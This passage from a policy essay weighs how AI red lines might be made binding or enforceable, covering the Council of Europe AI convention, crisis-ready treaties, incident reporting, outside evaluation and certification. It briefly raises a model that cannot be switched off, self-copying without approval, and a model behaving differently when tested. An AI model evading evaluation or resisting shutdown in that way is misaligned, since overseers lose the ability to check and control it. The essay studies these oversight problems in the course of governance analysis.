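Much of this disagreement is about whether nonbinding promises lead to binding ones or replace them, and there is evidence for both. The North Sea declarations made later pollution laws easier to agree on, and California turned developers' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. But developers made promises to the White House in 2023 and again in 2026, with no federal law in between. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the second set will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Fauchet himself would start with an agreement among the leading companies on limits and how to verify them, not with a treaty.

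### The binding AI treaty that already exists

States have written a binding treaty on AI, but it contains no red lines. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate, and set up independent oversight.

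The exemptions cover most of what the Global Call is worried about.

| Subject | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| **National defence** | Nothing, because it is outside the convention's scope |
| **National security** | Parties don't have to apply the convention, but must still respect international law |
| **Research on systems not yet available for use** | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
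| **Private companies** | Parties must address the risks, but may choose their own measures |
| **Banning a use of AI** | Parties must "assess the need" for a ban on uses they consider incompatible with these values |

A defence ministry that ran its supply network with a model it couldn't switch off would not violate this treaty, but it would arguably violate the Paris Call, which isn't binding. A government that crossed this red line would therefore be more exposed under the nonbinding text than under the treaty.

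Enforcement is also light. Each party reports on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave with about three months' notice. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, which is too slow for a fast-moving technology.

The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status list kept by the Dutch government, showed 21 signatories in October 2026 and only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. Even if four more had followed on 5 December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April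 2027. A technical threshold agreed in 2024 would have been out of date by then, according to Fauchet's estimate.

The European Union's ratification is also weak evidence that the convention changes anyone's behaviour. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted three months before the convention opened for signature. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified. China has not signed. Because it took no part in drafting the text, it could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every party would have to consent.

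The next step can be slow. Switzerland helped draft the convention and signed it in March 2025, but CADE Project's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* said that public consultation on the necessary changes to Swiss law would begin only by the end of 2026. Switzerland may also carry out part of the convention through soft law. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes officials discussing voluntary industry declarations, codes of ethics and standards as ways to put the convention into practice.

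Judging the convention only by what it leaves out would be unfair, because its drafters were mainly concerned with issues such as discrimination and surveillance, and they expected further instruments to supplement it. States followed the vague Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with the much stricter Montreal Protocol two years later. But the AI convention would have to expand into areas that its members chose to exclude.

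### A treaty kept ready for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may accept strong rules only after a disaster, so they propose drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming chemicals used in cooling. An American-led draft existed years before a deal was politically possible, so governments could move quickly once it was.

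Such a draft needs to settle the main obligations, technical language and general approach to enforcement in advance. It should be modular, because nobody knows whether the crisis will involve a financial crash, a weapon or a runaway model, and it should rely on existing enforcement bodies where it can. Governments could also agree beforehand on red lines that trigger a set response. For example, if someone used AI to help design a biological weapon, states would start sharing threat reports without negotiating first.

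The loss-avoidance condition helps explain why preparing a draft treaty in advance might work. Before a disaster, governments may put the harm from a breach at, say, 40 and prefer soft law. Afterwards they may put it at 400 and, by the same calculation, prefer a treaty. Having a draft ready matters because that preference may not last long.

But the plan has a large gap, because it assumes that the world can recover from the first disaster. It also depends on that disaster being the kind that leads to cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger international banking rules, with COVID-19, which killed millions and produced little lasting cooperation. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable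 institutions already exist. If one country's model caused an accident that mostly hurt its rival, the harm would not be shared, and the accident would probably end in accusations.

Kigali also makes the prospects for an AI treaty look slightly better than they are. Governments were amending a treaty that had worked for more than 25 years and already had a fund to help poorer countries comply. An AI treaty would have no such record or fund. Still, drafting one takes little money, and if officials argue over what "loss of control" means now, they won't have to start that argument in an emergency.

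### Raising exposure without a treaty

Governments can make a nonbinding red line riskier to break without changing its legal form. In the example of the defence ministry with no off switch, the government lost 7 from an acknowledged breach, but its expected loss was only 0.84. Turning the same vague text into a treaty might double the loss from an acknowledged breach to 14, which would raise the expected loss to 1.68. That is well below the 3 that the ministry gained by cheating. The loss from an acknowledged breach would have to reach 25 for a treaty alone to deter the ministry. A clear text with good inspections raised the expected loss to 5.67 without a treaty.

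Precise thresholds make a breach harder to deny. The IDAIS statement contains both precise and vague rules. Under one, no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval, which testers can check. Under another, no system should "unduly increase its power and influence", and a government could argue at length about what "unduly" means. Fauchet describes a recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that has the same problem. Developers would agree on common limits to capability and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Until someone defines that milestone exactly, each developer can decide for itself when it has been reached.

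A precise red line has drawbacks too. Developers may go right up to it, and a threshold based on computing power becomes less meaningful as people learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Signatories could set a date for reviewing the threshold and agree that it stands until they replace it.

A duty to report incidents adds a second promise that is easier to check than the first. Outsiders can establish that a company knew its model had broken into another firm's network and told nobody, even though they may never establish whether the company was careless. The penalty for concealing an accident has to be larger than the penalty for reporting it. If the penalty is 3 for a reported accident and 12 for a concealed one that is discovered, the company will report whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If both penalties are 3, it does better to keep quiet unless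 it is certain to be caught. The new channel between the United States and China could carry such reports, although nothing yet suggests that either side has promised to send any.

Outside evaluation raises the chance of detecting a breach, and can do so before any harm occurs. Developers needn't hand over the model weights, since evaluators can learn a good deal by giving a model tasks and recording what it does. China might accept this more readily than sharing weights, but it is a weaker check, because a model may behave differently when tested and the developer decides which model to present. Publishing the results matters as much as running the tests, because otherwise the only people who learn of a breach are those with the most reason to hide it.

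Governments and companies can also name the people responsible for keeping a red line. Each government could appoint an official, and each company an executive, to sign a public statement every year that nobody under their authority has crossed it. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, a 2002 American law required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for violations. A nonbinding version wouldn't carry those penalties, but it would give the signers a personal reason to ask awkward questions before signing. It would also help a little with the problem of short horizons, because an official may care about her reputation long after the government that appointed her has gone.

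None of these measures stops a government from abandoning the promise openly, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Signatories could at least agree to give a year's notice and to keep admitting evaluators during that year, which would give the others time to respond.
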